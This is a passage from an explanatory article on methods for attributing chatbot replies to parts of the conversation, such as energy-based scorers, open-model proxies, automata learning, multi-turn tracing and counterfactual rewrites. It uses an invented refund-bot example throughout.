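Rezaee and colleagues' method, ESCI, trains an energy-based model on 20,000 prompts and replies collected from the target model. This network gives each pair of prompt *x* and reply *y* a single number, the energy *E*(*x*, *y*), which should be low when the two belong together. Unlike probabilities, energies don't have to add up to one over all possible texts.

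The network first converts every sentence into an embedding. It then adjusts each embedding to its context, compares the prompt's sentences with the reply's, and combines the results into the energy. Training is contrastive, meaning that the network learns to tell real pairs from wrong ones. For each real pair, it minimizes

*L* = −log [ *h*(*x*, *y*) / (*h*(*x*, *y*) + Σ *h*(*x*′, *y*′)) ], with *h*(*x*, *y*) = exp(−*E*(*x*, *y*) / 0.1)

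where the sum runs over the wrong pairs. The loss falls when the real pair's energy drops or the wrong pairs' energies rise.

The choice of wrong pairs affects what the network learns. Rezaee and colleagues use two objectives. The fidelity objective contrasts the target's reply with other replies to the same prompt, such as one written by a person or by GPT-2 Medium, an old OpenAI model. The dependency objective removes some sentences from the prompt and the reply, then contrasts what is left with parts of other prompts and replies. The combined loss weights the fidelity objective at 0.1 and the dependency objective at 0.9.

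A second network, the interpreter, is then trained using the energy model to select the prompt sentences that explain a chosen sentence of the reply. It gives each prompt sentence a weight between 0 and 1. Its loss is the energy of the selected sentences paired with the chosen reply sentence, minus the energy of the unselected sentences paired with the same reply sentence, plus a small penalty for selecting many sentences. For "You will get a full refund", the interpreter should select the sentences about the illness and the insurance, because they fit the promise and the remaining sentences do not.

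Rezaee and colleagues tested ESCI on Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B (a small open model from Google) and GPT-4o-Mini (a closed OpenAI model). Some prompts were questions from the HC3 collection, which covers Reddit, medicine and law. Others were lists of facts from WikiBio that the model had to turn into a short biography.

#### What the ablation found

Rezaee and colleagues ran an ablation, removing parts of the method to find out what each contributes. They trained the energy model on each objective alone and on both together, using GPT-4o-Mini's replies to HC3 questions.

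| Test | Fidelity only | Dependency only | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers the true source to a distractor | 57.2% | 84.2% | 95.4% |
| Ranks the user's question first among the prompt's sentences (1 = always) | 0.685 | 0.822 | 0.894 |
| Rank correlation with ratings of how informative each reply sentence is | 0.231 | 0.485 | 0.712 |

In the first test, the energy model had to pick which of two prompt sentences on the same topic had led to a given reply sentence. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The model trained only on fidelity barely did better, because it could recognize GPT-4o-Mini's replies without using the prompt, often from openings such as "Okay!". A network trained this way on the support bot's replies might recognize them by "I'm sorry to hear that" and learn nothing about why the bot promises refunds.

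A stand-in model can predict or recognize a system's output without identifying what the output depends on. If it has only seen ordinary conversations, it can do well on them by using cues that the system doesn't use. A stand-in that predicted the reply to every possible conversation, including all the altered ones, would also capture what the replies depend on.

The energy model trained only on dependency was less sensitive to filler than the one trained on the combined objective, but its guidance was so unstable that the interpreter trained on it did not converge.

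The 95.4% is also weaker evidence than it appears. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, wrote the 500 test cases and labeled the true source in each. The energy model usually matched Gemini's labels for which sentence logically supports the reply, but this doesn't show that GPT-4o-Mini would have replied differently without that sentence.

#### Whether the selected sentences matter to the target

The faithfulness tests do query the target model again. Rezaee and colleagues gave it only the selected sentences, and then only the remaining ones. Another model scored how strongly each text it generated entailed the original reply sentence, and the difference between the two scores is the faithfulness gap. A positive gap means the selected sentences preserved the statement better than the rest. The table shows the gaps on WikiBio.

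| How the sentences were selected | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| ESCI | 0.108 | 0.228 |
| LIME with text-only access | 0.131 | 0.250 |
| Asking Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.120 | 0.240 |
| Asking the target model itself | 0.066 | 0.289 |
| Matching words | 0.060 | 0.180 |
| At random | −0.244 | −0.283 |

ESCI came close to LIME without querying the target model to produce an individual explanation. According to the paper, ESCI also exceeded the targets' explanations of themselves, but that holds only for Llama. Gemma's own explanations had a larger gap than ESCI's.

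The result also depends on the similarity measure. With cosine similarity between embeddings, ESCI's gap was only 0.023 for both models, while word matching reached 0.240 and 0.247, and LIME about 0.30. Word matching has an advantage on WikiBio because the biographies largely repeat the facts in the prompt.

Gaps are comparable only between methods that select similar numbers of sentences, which limits the comparison with random selection. The random method selected few sentences, so the remainder contained most of the facts and preserved more of the reply. If it had selected half the sentences, its average gap would have been about zero.

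The faithfulness tables cover Llama and Gemma, but not GPT-4o-Mini. For GPT-4o-Mini, a closed model, the paper reports only how often ESCI agreed with other language models' explanations, which is evidence of plausibility. In one example, a user wrote "fuel octane." and then asked about a Nissan Versa. ESCI gave the fragment a score of 0.88 and the question 0.12, while two language models gave the question 0.70 and the fragment nothing. Removing each sentence in turn and asking again would help settle which explanation was better.

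#### Correlation in the training conversations

Rezaee and colleagues describe their method as observational rather than causal, although they suggest that the selected sentences can be evidence of possible causes. The distinction matters in the refund example. Suppose all the customers in the recorded conversations are ill, and 90% of gold members have insurance compared with 30% of other customers. The bot would then promise a refund to 82% of gold members and 34% of the others. A stand-in trained on these conversations could easily link membership to refunds, even though membership has no effect on the bot's decision.

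ESCI periodically collects fresh replies to masked prompts, which is a partial safeguard. The dependency objective does not help in the same way, because it removes sentences from the prompt without collecting a new reply from the target. To separate membership from insurance, an investigator would need training conversations in which the two vary independently.

How many queries ESCI saves depends on the method it replaces. Rezaee and colleagues calculate that it makes up for its 20,000 training queries after 20 prompts, compared with a version of LIME that uses 1,000 queries per prompt. Occlusion needs only 320 queries for a prompt of 15 sentences, with 20 replies per version, so ESCI would take 63 such prompts to make up for its training queries. An update to the target model could also make the training replies out of date.

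### Using an open model in place of the closed one

An investigator can skip the training and use an existing open model. *RoPE-LIME* (Picov and Goru, 2026) queries GPT-4o-mini once to get a reply, then removes parts of the prompt and measures how the probability of that fixed reply changes under Qwen-8B, a small open model from Alibaba. This requires no further queries to GPT-4o-mini, but the probabilities are Qwen's. In the refund case, the method would find which of the customer's words make the bot's promise likely under Qwen, but the actual promise may have had other causes.

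Picov and Goru compared their method, *RoPE-LIME*, with gSMILE, an adaptation of LIME that sends every altered prompt to the closed model. They labelled the five most influential words in each of 50 short questions by hand. *RoPE-LIME* matched these labels with an F1 score of 0.508, against 0.368 for gSMILE (1 is a perfect match). On another measure, where 0.5 is chance, the scores were 0.563 and 0.431. Picov and Goru conclude that faithful explanations don't require repeated queries to the closed model. However, they compared the scores only with human labels, so the experiment is evidence that the explanations are plausible to people rather than faithful to the model.

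*Focus-LIME* (2026) uses a proxy for part of the explanation process, selecting the neighbourhood of variants, when it explains how a model handles a long input.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Revitalizing Black-Box Interpretability*, test the open model against the closed one before relying on it. They fit LIME or Kernel SHAP to a cheap proxy and measure how well the resulting explanation predicts the target's outputs on altered inputs. They also fit an explanation to the target itself. If *q* is the fidelity of an explanation, the proxy passes for a whole task when

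average of (*q*(proxy) − 0.9 × *q*(target)) > 0

with 99% confidence, after comparisons on at most 50 inputs. For each new input, the proxy must also give the same answer as the target.

This is a stronger check than human labels because it uses the target's behaviour. Liu and colleagues tested 12 models on sentiment classification, multiple-choice questions and short factual answers. They report that proxies kept over 90% of the original fidelity at 11% of the cost. But the screen accepts only proxies that appear to reach 90%, so the fidelity figure partly reflects the rule for choosing them. A proxy can also pass when the original explanation is poor. The best linear surrogate in the refund example had an R² of 0.72, so by that measure a proxy could pass with 0.65.

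The savings also varied by task. For GPT-4o with LIME, the cost of explanations fell by an average of 8.7-fold on sentiment but only 3.4-fold on multiple-choice questions. Screening can take 50,000 requests to the target, because each of the 50 inputs needs 1,000 variants, so it makes sense only for a company that wants many explanations of the same task.

### Do explanations transfer between models?

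Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, measured directly whether models that give similar answers also depend on the same sentences. They used 3,270 true-or-false questions about short passages, from a dataset called BoolQ, and eleven models. For each question, they computed the log-odds of the answer,

ℓ(*x*) = log P(true | *x*) − log P(false | *x*)

and then removed one sentence at a time. The change in ℓ is that sentence's attribution, which is an occlusion score on a logarithmic scale. For each pair of models, they calculated *r*² for a straight-line fit between the two sets of numbers.

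When one model was open and the other closed, the median *r*² was 0.669 for the log-odds and 0.404 for the attributions. The attribution *r*² ranged from 0.031 to 0.555. Random variation explains little of the shortfall, since repeated runs of the same model agreed closely. With single words instead of sentences, the median fell to 0.130.

A breakdown by question only partly supports the pattern these numbers suggest, that models agree more on the answer than on the reasons for it.

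| Questions | *r*² for log-odds | *r*² for attributions |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.669 | 0.404 |
| Correct answer is "true" | 0.429 | 0.388 |
| Correct answer is "false" | 0.333 | 0.320 |
| "True", and both models are right | 0.188 | 0.533 |
| "False", and both models are right | 0.150 | 0.489 |

Two models that usually answer correctly both give high log-odds to true statements and low log-odds to false ones, which is enough to produce a high correlation even if they are confident about different questions. Among questions with the same correct answer, most of the gap disappears, and when both models are right, it reverses. Still, agreement on answers helps in choosing a stand-in. Across all pairs of models, the rank correlation between the two measures was 0.94.

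Average agreement also hides large differences between questions. Chlenski and colleagues tested Qwen 2.5-14B as a stand-in for GPT-4o and ranked the questions by how strongly Qwen's answer depended on a single sentence of the passage. The sentence that most influenced Qwen was also the most influential for GPT-4o in 82% of cases in the top third, compared with 47% for the rest. Chance would give 29% in the top third, and choosing the sentence that shared the most words with the question gave 63%. Qwen's confidence in its answer did not predict agreement, so confidence is not a useful guide to when a stand-in can be trusted.

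Attention patterns were very similar among open models, with a median *r*² of 0.904. But when Chlenski and colleagues used an open stand-in's average attention to predict a closed model's attributions, the median was 0.001. An investigator who looked only at attention could conclude that the models work alike and still learn almost nothing about which sentences push a closed model towards its answer.

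The evidence covers a limited set of systems. Chlenski and colleagues treated six models as closed: three large Llama models that they reached through an interface, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. They excluded the Claude and GPT-5 families because these provide no log-probabilities. They tested only questions with fixed answers, so agreement on free replies in a long conversation could be quite different.

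An investigator with text-only access can run a similar check by removing sentences from a sample of conversations and comparing how the promise rate changes in the stand-in and the closed system. With 50 conversations of 15 sentences and 20 replies per version, this takes 16,000 requests to the closed system, nearly as many as training ESCI, but it shows whether the stand-in's explanations hold for that system.

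### Extracting a model that people can read

Energy models and open language models are both hard to read, so for a narrow task an investigator can look for a small set of rules instead. A decision tree for the refund example would check whether the customer is ill and then whether they are insured. A Mealy machine, which is a type of finite-state machine, can also represent the order of messages. It is always in one of a limited number of states, and its current state and the incoming message together determine its reply and its next state.

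The invented machine below describes the refund bot. The middle columns show the next state after each message.

| State | "I'm ill" | "I'm insured" | "I'm a gold member" | Reply to "Will I get a refund?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0: neither fact known | 1 | 2 | 0 | No promise |
| 1: illness known | 1 | 3 | 1 | No promise |
| 2: insurance known | 3 | 2 | 2 | No promise |
| 3: both known | 3 | 3 | 3 | Promise |

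Membership never changes the state, and only the two facts together lead to a promise. Unlike a list of scores, the machine shows this directly.

Active automata learning builds such a machine by choosing which queries to make. The L* algorithm comes from a framework by the computer scientist Dana Angluin, in which the learner uses two types of query, as *Active Automata Learning with Adaptive Distinguishing Sequences* (2019) explains. A membership query originally asked whether a string belongs to a formal language. For a chatbot, the learner instead sends a sequence of messages and records the replies. An equivalence query asks whether a proposed machine matches the system, and returns a counterexample if not.

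In the refund case, the learner might first send "Will I get a refund?" after each fact alone. The replies don't promise one, so the learner can't distinguish the conversations and proposes a machine with one state. A test with both facts then produces a promise. This counterexample shows that "I'm ill" changed the bot's state, because adding "I'm insured" after it leads to a promise, while adding it at the start does not. The learner splits the state and repeats the process until it finds no more differences.

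No chatbot can answer an equivalence query, so the learner instead sends test conversations and accepts the machine if its predictions match all the replies. *State machine inference of QUIC* (2019), which applied the technique to an internet protocol, notes that a black-box learner can never be certain that its model is complete. According to *Efficient Black-Box Checking via Model Checking with Strengthened Specifications* (2021), some test methods guarantee a correct result, but only if the number of states is known, which it usually isn't.

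Rare rules are therefore easy to miss. Suppose there are 20 types of message, and the bot grants an exception only after receiving three particular types, in any order. A random sequence of three messages has a 0.00075 probability of containing all three, so 1,000 random tests would have a 47% chance of missing the exception.

The technique also relies on assumptions that suit protocols better than chatbots. *The Closer You Look, The More You Learn* (2021) lists two, that the system has finitely many states and that the learner knows the input language in advance. Customers can write anything, so the investigator has to sort messages into types and pick a wording for each. If the bot treats "I'm ill" and "I have pneumonia" differently, a machine that groups them as one type will be wrong. The learner also has to return the system to its starting state between queries, which for a chatbot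 means starting a new conversation with no stored memory.

Random replies can also cause errors, even if the learner takes the most common of five replies as the bot's answer. If the true promise rate is 0.10, the learner would wrongly record a promise 0.9% of the time. Over 200 such queries, it would make nearly two errors on average, and a single error can add a state that the bot does not have to the learned model.

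Researchers have begun to extract related structures from current chatbots. *Mining Workflow Graphs for Black-Box Boundary Testing of Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) concerns workflow graphs for agents built on language models, and its references include Angluin's work and Dialog2Flow, a method for extracting dialogue flows automatically. A graph built only from recorded conversations has the same weakness as a scorer trained on them. It might show that refunds often follow a mention of gold membership, but an investigator would still have to send the bot conversations with and without that mention to find out whether it affects refunds.

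## Tracing a reply through earlier turns

Removing a sentence from a recorded conversation leaves every other turn unchanged, including replies the bot wrote partly in response to that sentence. Each reply becomes input for the next, so a fact in the customer's first message can influence the final reply through something the bot wrote in between.

### Direct and total effects

In another version of the refund conversation, the customer starts with both facts: "I have pneumonia and can't fly on Friday. I have travel insurance." The bot answers, "You qualify for a refund. Shall I cancel the booking?" The customer writes, "Yes, please," and the bot replies, "Done. You will get a full refund."

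The direct effect of the illness is the change in the probability of that promise when the investigator deletes the illness and keeps the two middle turns as recorded. The total effect is the change when the investigator deletes the illness and lets the conversation run again from there. If *x*₁ is the customer's first message, *x*₁′ the same message without the illness, *x*₂ and *x*₃ the middle turns and *y* the promise, then

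direct effect = P(*y* | *x*₁, *x*₂, *x*₃) − P(*y* | *x*₁′, *x*₂, *x*₃)

total effect = P(*y* | *x*₁) − P(*y* | *x*₁′), with P(*y* | *x*₁) = Σ P(*x*₂ | *x*₁) × P(*x*₃ | *x*₁, *x*₂) × P(*y* | *x*₁, *x*₂, *x*₃)

The sum runs over all possible middle turns. An investigator can sample *x*₂ and *y* from the bot, but *x*₃ comes from the customer. If the bot now answers, "Your fare isn't refundable. Shall I cancel anyway?", the recording doesn't show what the customer would have written. Estimating the total effect therefore requires a simulated user, usually a second language model that plays the customer.

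Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the bot tells the customer they qualify in 90% of runs when the first message mentions the illness and in 10% when it doesn't. If the bot says they qualify and the customer replies "Yes, please", it promises the refund 98% of the time when the first message mentions the illness and 93% of the time when it doesn't. If the bot refuses, it goes on to promise the refund 2% of the time when the customer accepts the refusal and 42% of the time when the customer objects.

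| Middle turns | Promise with illness | Promise without illness | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept as recorded | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.05 |
| Run again, customer accepts a refusal | 0.88 | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| Run again, customer objects to a refusal | 0.92 | 0.47 | 0.45 |

The direct effect is small because "You qualify for a refund" is still in the input. Measuring only this effect would make the illness seem almost irrelevant. The total effect is much larger, but its size depends on how the simulated customer responds to a refusal.

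It is hard to know how realistic a simulated user is. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) used GPT-4o-mini as the user and checked several hundred conversations by hand. In less than 5% of the conversations, they found errors by the simulated user or by the programs that processed the assistant's answers. This shows that the simulator mostly followed its instructions, but not that it behaved like a person. They gave it all the information needed for the task and call their conversations idealized. A simulated customer with a complete list of facts might mention the illness after a refusal, when many real customers would give up.

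An investigator can avoid the simulator by replaying the recorded user messages and regenerating only the bot's replies. The result lies between a direct and a total effect, because it includes changes in what the bot writes but not in what the user writes. A replayed message may no longer fit the bot's new reply. For example, "Yes, please" makes sense after the refusal above, but not after a request for a booking number.

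### Shuffled and missing turns

*Do Neural Dialog Systems Use the Conversation History Effectively?* (Sankar, Subramanian and colleagues, 2019) is an early study of direct effects. The researchers trained small dialogue models on four collections of conversations and altered the history in ten ways. They kept the reply fixed and measured how much each change raised the reply's perplexity. The table shows results for DailyDialog, which the LERG experiments also used. An LSTM is an older type of neural network that reads text in sequence, and the transformer is the design behind current language models.

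| Change to the history | LSTM with attention | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| None (perplexity) | 29.65 | 28.73 |
| Shuffle the turns | +2.54 | +0.82 |
| Drop the first turn | +0.32 | +0.27 |
| Drop the last turn | +4.84 | +2.43 |
| Keep only the last turn | +4.76 | +3.28 |
| Shuffle the words in every turn | +2.82 | +0.15 |

Sankar and colleagues conclude that the models leave much of the information available to them unused. The transformer's perplexity barely rose even when the words in every turn were shuffled. However, a small increase can also mean that the reply didn't depend much on the history, since a line such as "How much is it?" fits many conversations. In a dataset of conversations where two people have to work out which friend they share, keeping only the last turn raised the transformer's perplexity from 10.6 to 30.7. These models had only two layers, so the results are weak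 evidence about current systems, but later studies still alter the history and measure the change.

### Instructions spread over several turns

Laban and Hayashi studied what happens when users give their requirements gradually. They took 600 instructions for six tasks, including programming, arithmetic and summarizing documents, and split each one into pieces. A problem about making snowballs, for example, became a question about when Jay will be ready, followed by separate messages about his speed, his target and how fast the snowballs melt. A simulated user revealed at most one piece per turn. The experiment covered 15 models, from Llama-3.1-8B to Gemini 2.5 Pro. It included ten runs per instruction in each format and more than 200,000 simulated conversations.

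When models received an instruction in pieces over several turns, their performance was on average 39% lower than when they received the full instruction at once. Rewording explains little of this drop, because models that received all the pieces as a list in one message achieved 95.1% of their performance on the full instruction. Much of the loss came from inconsistency. The score of a good run (the 90th percentile) fell by 16%, but the gap between good and bad runs (the 90th and 10th percentiles) more than doubled. Even with the temperature at zero for both the assistant and the simulated user, a gap of about 30 points remained on a 100-point scale. An investigator who regenerates several turns therefore needs more repetitions than one who regenerates a single reply.

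The drop has at least two possible causes. The information arrived late, and the models' earlier replies, which often contained premature answers, stayed in the input. A further test gives some evidence for the second cause. When the user restated every piece in a final message, GPT-4o's average score on four tasks rose from 59.1 to 76.6, but it scored 90.9 when it received the same pieces in one message with no earlier conversation. The last message contained the same information in both cases, so something in the earlier conversation probably lowered the score, though this test can't separate the effect of the assistant's replies from that of the scattered user messages.

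### Removing the assistant's own replies

In two studies from 2026, researchers replaced the assistant's earlier replies to see how much they mattered. In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues used real conversations from two public collections and four models, including GPT-5.2. They replaced every earlier assistant reply with "[Response provided]" in one condition and with a one-sentence summary in another. GPT-5 then judged the new replies against those written with the full history. Replies written from summaries were often better than those written from the full text, while placeholders lowered quality modestly. One reason the history mattered so little is that 36.4% of the later user messages could be answered without any of it.

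Huang and colleagues also looked for context pollution, their term for cases where an earlier assistant turn makes a later reply worse. In one example, a user asked for code that used UMAP, a method for reducing the number of dimensions in data, and later asked for t-SNE instead. The model carried over a setting from its UMAP code, which caused a bug. A language model classified 104 of 729 GPT-5.2 replies (14.3%) as having this kind of problem.

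To test whether long histories in general caused the problems, Huang and colleagues took the 96 flagged replies in the three main categories and replaced the earlier assistant turns with unrelated text of the same length. None of the regenerated replies had the problem. This is weaker evidence against length as the cause than it seems, because a UMAP setting, for example, can hardly carry over from a history that no longer contains it. Some of the problems might also have disappeared if the replies had been regenerated with the original history. The filler also affected some replies directly, and in one case GPT-5.2 apologized for the "unrelated garbage text" in its earlier replies.

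In *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) applied the same idea to Laban and Hayashi's split instructions. They tested GPT-5.6 Luna, Grok 4.5, GPT-4o, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3-14B. In 2,973 recorded conversations, they replaced every earlier assistant reply with "Acknowledged" and regenerated only the final reply, which measures the direct effect of all the earlier replies together. The average score rose from 0.550 to 0.577 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a 95% confidence interval for the increase of 0.013 to 0.041.

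That small average combines large effects in opposite directions. Scores rose by 0.223 on tasks that involved calling software functions but fell by 0.133 on programming, where earlier drafts of the code may have helped. DeepSeek V3.2's overall score fell by 0.149. In a subset of 264 conversations, a single "Acknowledged" raised the score by 0.069, and repeating the word to match the original length raised it by 0.068, so shorter input does not explain the gain.

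Li and colleagues then chose 237 conversations in which a model had done worse than with the full instruction. They replaced one assistant reply at a time, replayed the recorded user messages and regenerated all the later replies. At least one replacement improved the final score in 63.7% of these conversations, although most individual replacements changed nothing. Among tasks with a right or wrong answer, 48.4% of the failed conversations had at least one replacement that led to success. A turn's distance from the end had almost no relation to its effect, so an investigator can't reduce the number of queries by testing only the most recent turns.

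The 48.4% probably overstates the effect of the replacements. Li and colleagues selected conversations that had gone badly and tried about six replacements in each. If rerunning a failed conversation unchanged had a 10% chance of success, six independent reruns would produce at least one success 47% of the time. The models ran at temperature zero, which reduced this randomness but did not remove it. When Li and colleagues repeated 60 of the largest effects twice, only 43 had the same direction in all three runs. Rerunning the unedited conversations as many times as the edited ones would show how much of the improvement is due to chance.

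### Tracing sources with Tokengeist

Editing every turn and regenerating what follows takes many queries. *Tokengeist* (Tang, Barke and Agarwal, 2026) presents a method that instead uses a finished transcript to trace a statement back to where its information entered the conversation.

One of their examples closely resembles the refund case. An airline's bot wrote, "your travel insurance will provide a full refund". Four turns earlier, it had used the customer's health reason and an insurance record a tool had returned to decide that the customer was eligible. It had found that record using a user ID from near the start of the conversation. A single attribution pass over the whole transcript gave the highest score to the tool message confirming the cancellation, which did not mention insurance. The pass missed both the health reason and the user ID.

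Tokengeist repeats the attribution step for each intermediate turn:

1. The program takes the chosen words of the reply and scores every sentence in the earlier turns. A turn's score is that of its highest-scoring sentence.
2. It keeps the three highest-scoring turns.
3. If one of them is a user or system message, the trace stops there.
4. If one is an assistant turn, the program scores the turns before it to find what that whole turn drew on.
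5. If one is a tool result, the program links it to the assistant turn that called the tool and continues from that turn. It needs no score for this link.
6. It continues for up to eight steps, then removes any link that scores below 85% of the strongest link from the same turn.

The result is a graph that leads from the statement back to its sources. When two paths reach the same turn, the program adds a second link to that turn instead of duplicating it. In the worst case, the number of scoring steps is on the order of 3⁸, but most paths end early. With attention scores, tracing a statement took about three to four times as long as a single pass.

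Tang and colleagues call the loss of the original source in a single pass "provenance collapse". They argue that once the bot has restated a fact, the model has little need to attend to the original again. But original sources also tend to be further back in the conversation, and models use distant text less well. Among sources within four turns of a statement in one dataset, single-pass attention found 59.1% of those one step away and 21.0% of those two or three steps away. For sources one step away, the share fell to 18.6% at ten turns or more. Tang and colleagues consider the number of steps more important, citing near-zero recovery at four or more steps, but they warn that a group of 15 such sources is too small to interpret. The larger groups suggest that distance matters about as much as the number of steps.

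### What the benchmark numbers test

The test set, MTCABench, contains 3,970 statements from 685 conversations. Of these conversations, 109 come from ConFETTI, a set of dialogues in areas such as travel, insurance and banking. The other 576 are simulated airline and retail conversations from TauBench, in which GPT-4.1 played the agent. Each statement has a reference graph of the turns it draws on, and the longest path in these graphs has 17 steps.

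In the paper's main result, source recall, the share of original sources found, rose from 11–38% with a single pass to 82–94% with Tokengeist. These ranges cover four models and both datasets, but only the scorer that averages attention weights across the whole model. The table compares all five scorers on TauBench, averaged over the four models. Edge F1 measures how well the links match the reference graph and, unlike source recall, penalizes wrong links.

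| Scorer | Source recall, single pass (%) | Source recall, Tokengeist (%) | Edge F1, single pass (%) | Edge F1, Tokengeist (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attention | 15.4 | 86.9 | 18.8 | 52.5 |
| AT2 (learned attention weights) | 19.9 | 86.2 | 18.1 | 54.5 |
| AttnTrace (attention on random subsets) | 28.1 | 64.8 | 11.9 | 20.8 |
| Text similarity | 39.8 | 76.5 | 10.3 | 14.7 |
| ContextCite (ablation) | 24.0 | 78.2 | 17.1 | 48.6 |

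Tokengeist improved every scorer, and most of the rise in source recall came from tracing back through assistant turns. The fixed links between tool results and tool calls added almost nothing to source recall on TauBench, but they accounted for roughly a third of the gain in edge F1 there and over half on ConFETTI. The annotation rules required the same links in the reference graphs, so part of the agreement between predicted and reference edges follows from those rules.

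The reference graphs record where information came from, which can differ from what caused the reply. GPT-5.4 chose the statements, and four OpenAI models independently drew the graphs by reading the transcripts. Most of the final graphs were selected by majority vote, and a person chose among the candidates for 52 difficult or borderline cases. Three of the authors reviewed 100 of GPT-5.4's initial graphs and accepted 95%, some with minor issues. The annotators were instructed to include only turns that were causally necessary, but nobody removed a turn to check whether the statement changed. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that the scores measure agreement with this annotation standard, not with the model's internal causes.

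Text similarity found 76.5% of the original sources when Tokengeist applied it repeatedly, even though it uses no information about how any model produced the reply. High source recall can therefore come from matching related text. The reference graphs also omit the company's policy, because it was not part of the recorded conversations. They therefore could not show that a refund promise came mainly from a rule in the system prompt.

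Reference traces can help locate errors. In one conversation, a customer asked to cancel a flight and a hotel, then corrected the request to just the hotel. The bot cancelled the flight anyway. The reference trace for its confirmation leads to the original request, not the correction, so a developer can see that the bot followed an outdated instruction.

### Attention and ablation compared

ContextCite comes closest to testing influence because it measures how hiding parts of the context changes the probability of a statement. When used with Tokengeist, it found fewer original sources than average attention did for every model and dataset. The results for links were mixed. On TauBench, ContextCite's edge F1 was higher than average attention's for two of the four models (55.3 against 52.3, and 54.0 against 50.0) and lower for the other two.

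These results don't show that attention is more faithful. Hiding one of two turns that state the same fact may not change the reply, as with the repeated cancellation, but the reference graph can still list that turn as a source. ContextCite had only 64 ablations to score a median of 77 sentences in the ConFETTI conversations, which makes its estimates less reliable. It took about 70 seconds per TauBench statement with Tokengeist, compared with just over one second for average attention.

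Both kinds of scorer need access to a model's internals, so Tang and colleagues ran the transcripts, which GPT-4.1 had helped to produce, through four small open models of up to 8 billion parameters. The scores describe how those four models relate the turns to one another. Results from Chlenski and colleagues suggest that an open model's attention is a poor guide to what influences a closed model.

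Tang and colleagues partly address this by having two of the open models rewrite the assistant turns and then trace their own text. For Llama-3.1-8B on TauBench, Tokengeist again beat a single pass, with an edge F1 of 58.7 against 32.1. But the models reproduced only about half of the original tool calls, and the statements that remained usable had shorter chains of sources. The experiment shows that recursion keeps its advantage when a model traces its own text, but it does not show that the open models identify what influenced GPT-4.1.

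An investigator with access to the closed system can check a trace by changing the source it leads to. In the airline example, the investigator would replace the customer's health reason, rerun the bot's eligibility decision, and count how often the bot still promises the refund.

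## Changing one attribute across many conversations

Replacing one customer's health reason shows how much it mattered in that conversation. To find out whether the bot generally treats ill customers differently, an investigator makes the same kind of change in many conversations and averages the results. The changed attribute can be a fact about the user, such as a name or an illness, or a feature of the writing, such as dialect or tone.

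### The average effect and its uncertainty

Suppose the investigator has *n* recorded refund requests. If *x*ᵢ is one request, *x*ᵢ′ is the same request with the attribute changed, and *v* is the probability of a refund promise, then

average effect = (1/*n*) Σ [*v*(*x*ᵢ′) − *v*(*x*ᵢ)]

The 95% confidence interval is this average plus or minus 1.96 × *s*/√*n*, where *s* is the standard deviation of the *n* differences.

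One reply to each version is enough to estimate the average effect, even with text-only access. In an invented study, an investigator rewrites 1,000 requests in informal English. The promise disappears in 60 cases, appears in 30 and stays the same in 910. The average effect is −0.03, with an interval from −0.049 to −0.011. Any money for more queries is better spent on new conversations than on repeating the same ones, because repeats average out only the randomness in the bot's replies, while new conversations also average out the differences between customers.

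The interval doesn't account for every problem with the result. If the investigator replaces every man's name with "Martha", the result applies only to the name "Martha", not to women's names in general, however many conversations there are. Opposite effects can also cancel out in the average. If informal English lowers the promise rate by 0.20 for half the customers and raises it by 0.20 for the other half, the average effect is zero.

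### What else a rewrite changes

A name carries more information than a person's likely gender or ethnicity. *Hi, my name is Martha* (2021) describes name swaps in conversations between two copies of BlenderBot 3B, an early chatbot. When one copy introduced itself as Prince, the other often asked whether its real name was "Prince Rogers Nelson". The chatbot was responding to the name of a famous musician, so its question is little evidence of how it treats other men. Using many names for each group reduces the effect of any one unusual name on the results.

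Changes to how a message is written are harder to isolate. A rewrite in dialect may also be shorter or leave out a detail. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025), which compares how clinicians and language models respond to such changes, notes that even a change of format can hide or play down clinical information. A paraphrase by the same rewriting model that leaves the attribute unchanged can again serve as a control.

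Some attributes also have consequences, and the investigator has to decide whether these should change too. Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals*, give the example of a patient who reports a cough, a sore throat and a loss of taste. A bad cough can cause a sore throat, so the sore throat is a mediator, meaning that the cough has part of its effect through it. Removing only the cough measures its direct effect, and letting the sore throat disappear too measures its total effect. The loss of taste should stay in either case because it is a confounder, caused by the same disease as the cough.

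### Rewriting and matching

Gat and colleagues turn this reasoning into a method for black-box models:

1. The investigator draws a causal graph, a diagram of which concepts influence which.
2. A language model rewrites each text so that one concept changes, with instructions to keep the confounders fixed.
3. The system under study processes the original and the rewrite.
4. The difference between the two outputs is the estimated effect for that text, and the average over all texts is the overall effect.

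Gat and colleagues also propose matching, which replaces the rewrite with an existing text. For the refund bot, the investigator could pair a request that mentions an illness with a recorded one that mentions a wedding but is otherwise similar. If the bot's replies are on record, this takes no new queries. To find good matches, they trained an embedding model that places a text close to its correct rewrites and far from texts in which the wrong concept changed. They used classifiers to discard training rewrites that had altered another concept. Matching was up to 1,000 times faster than rewriting.

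The test used CEBaB, a set of restaurant reviews that people had edited to change one concept, such as the quality of the service. Gat and colleagues compared the effects each method estimated with the effects of the human edits, for 24 kinds of change and five models that predict star ratings. The largest model was Llama 2, with 13 billion parameters. All five had published parameters, but the method needs only the probability of each rating, which can be estimated from repeated replies. The table shows the average error, where zero is perfect.

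| Method | One rewrite or match | Average of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Small model trained on human edits | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| ChatGPT, with three examples | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| ChatGPT, no examples | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Matching with the trained embeddings | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| Random matching | 0.66 | 0.54 |

Rewriting clearly did better than matching. Matching was limited by its small pool of about 730 reviews, few of which closely resembled the one under study. When Gat and colleagues added the human edits to the pool, their matching method's error fell to 0.09.

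They also prove that such methods are "order-faithful", meaning that the methods rank one concept above another only if its true effect is larger. The proof assumes that the rewrites give the right predictions on average, so it doesn't cover rewrites that change too much or too little.

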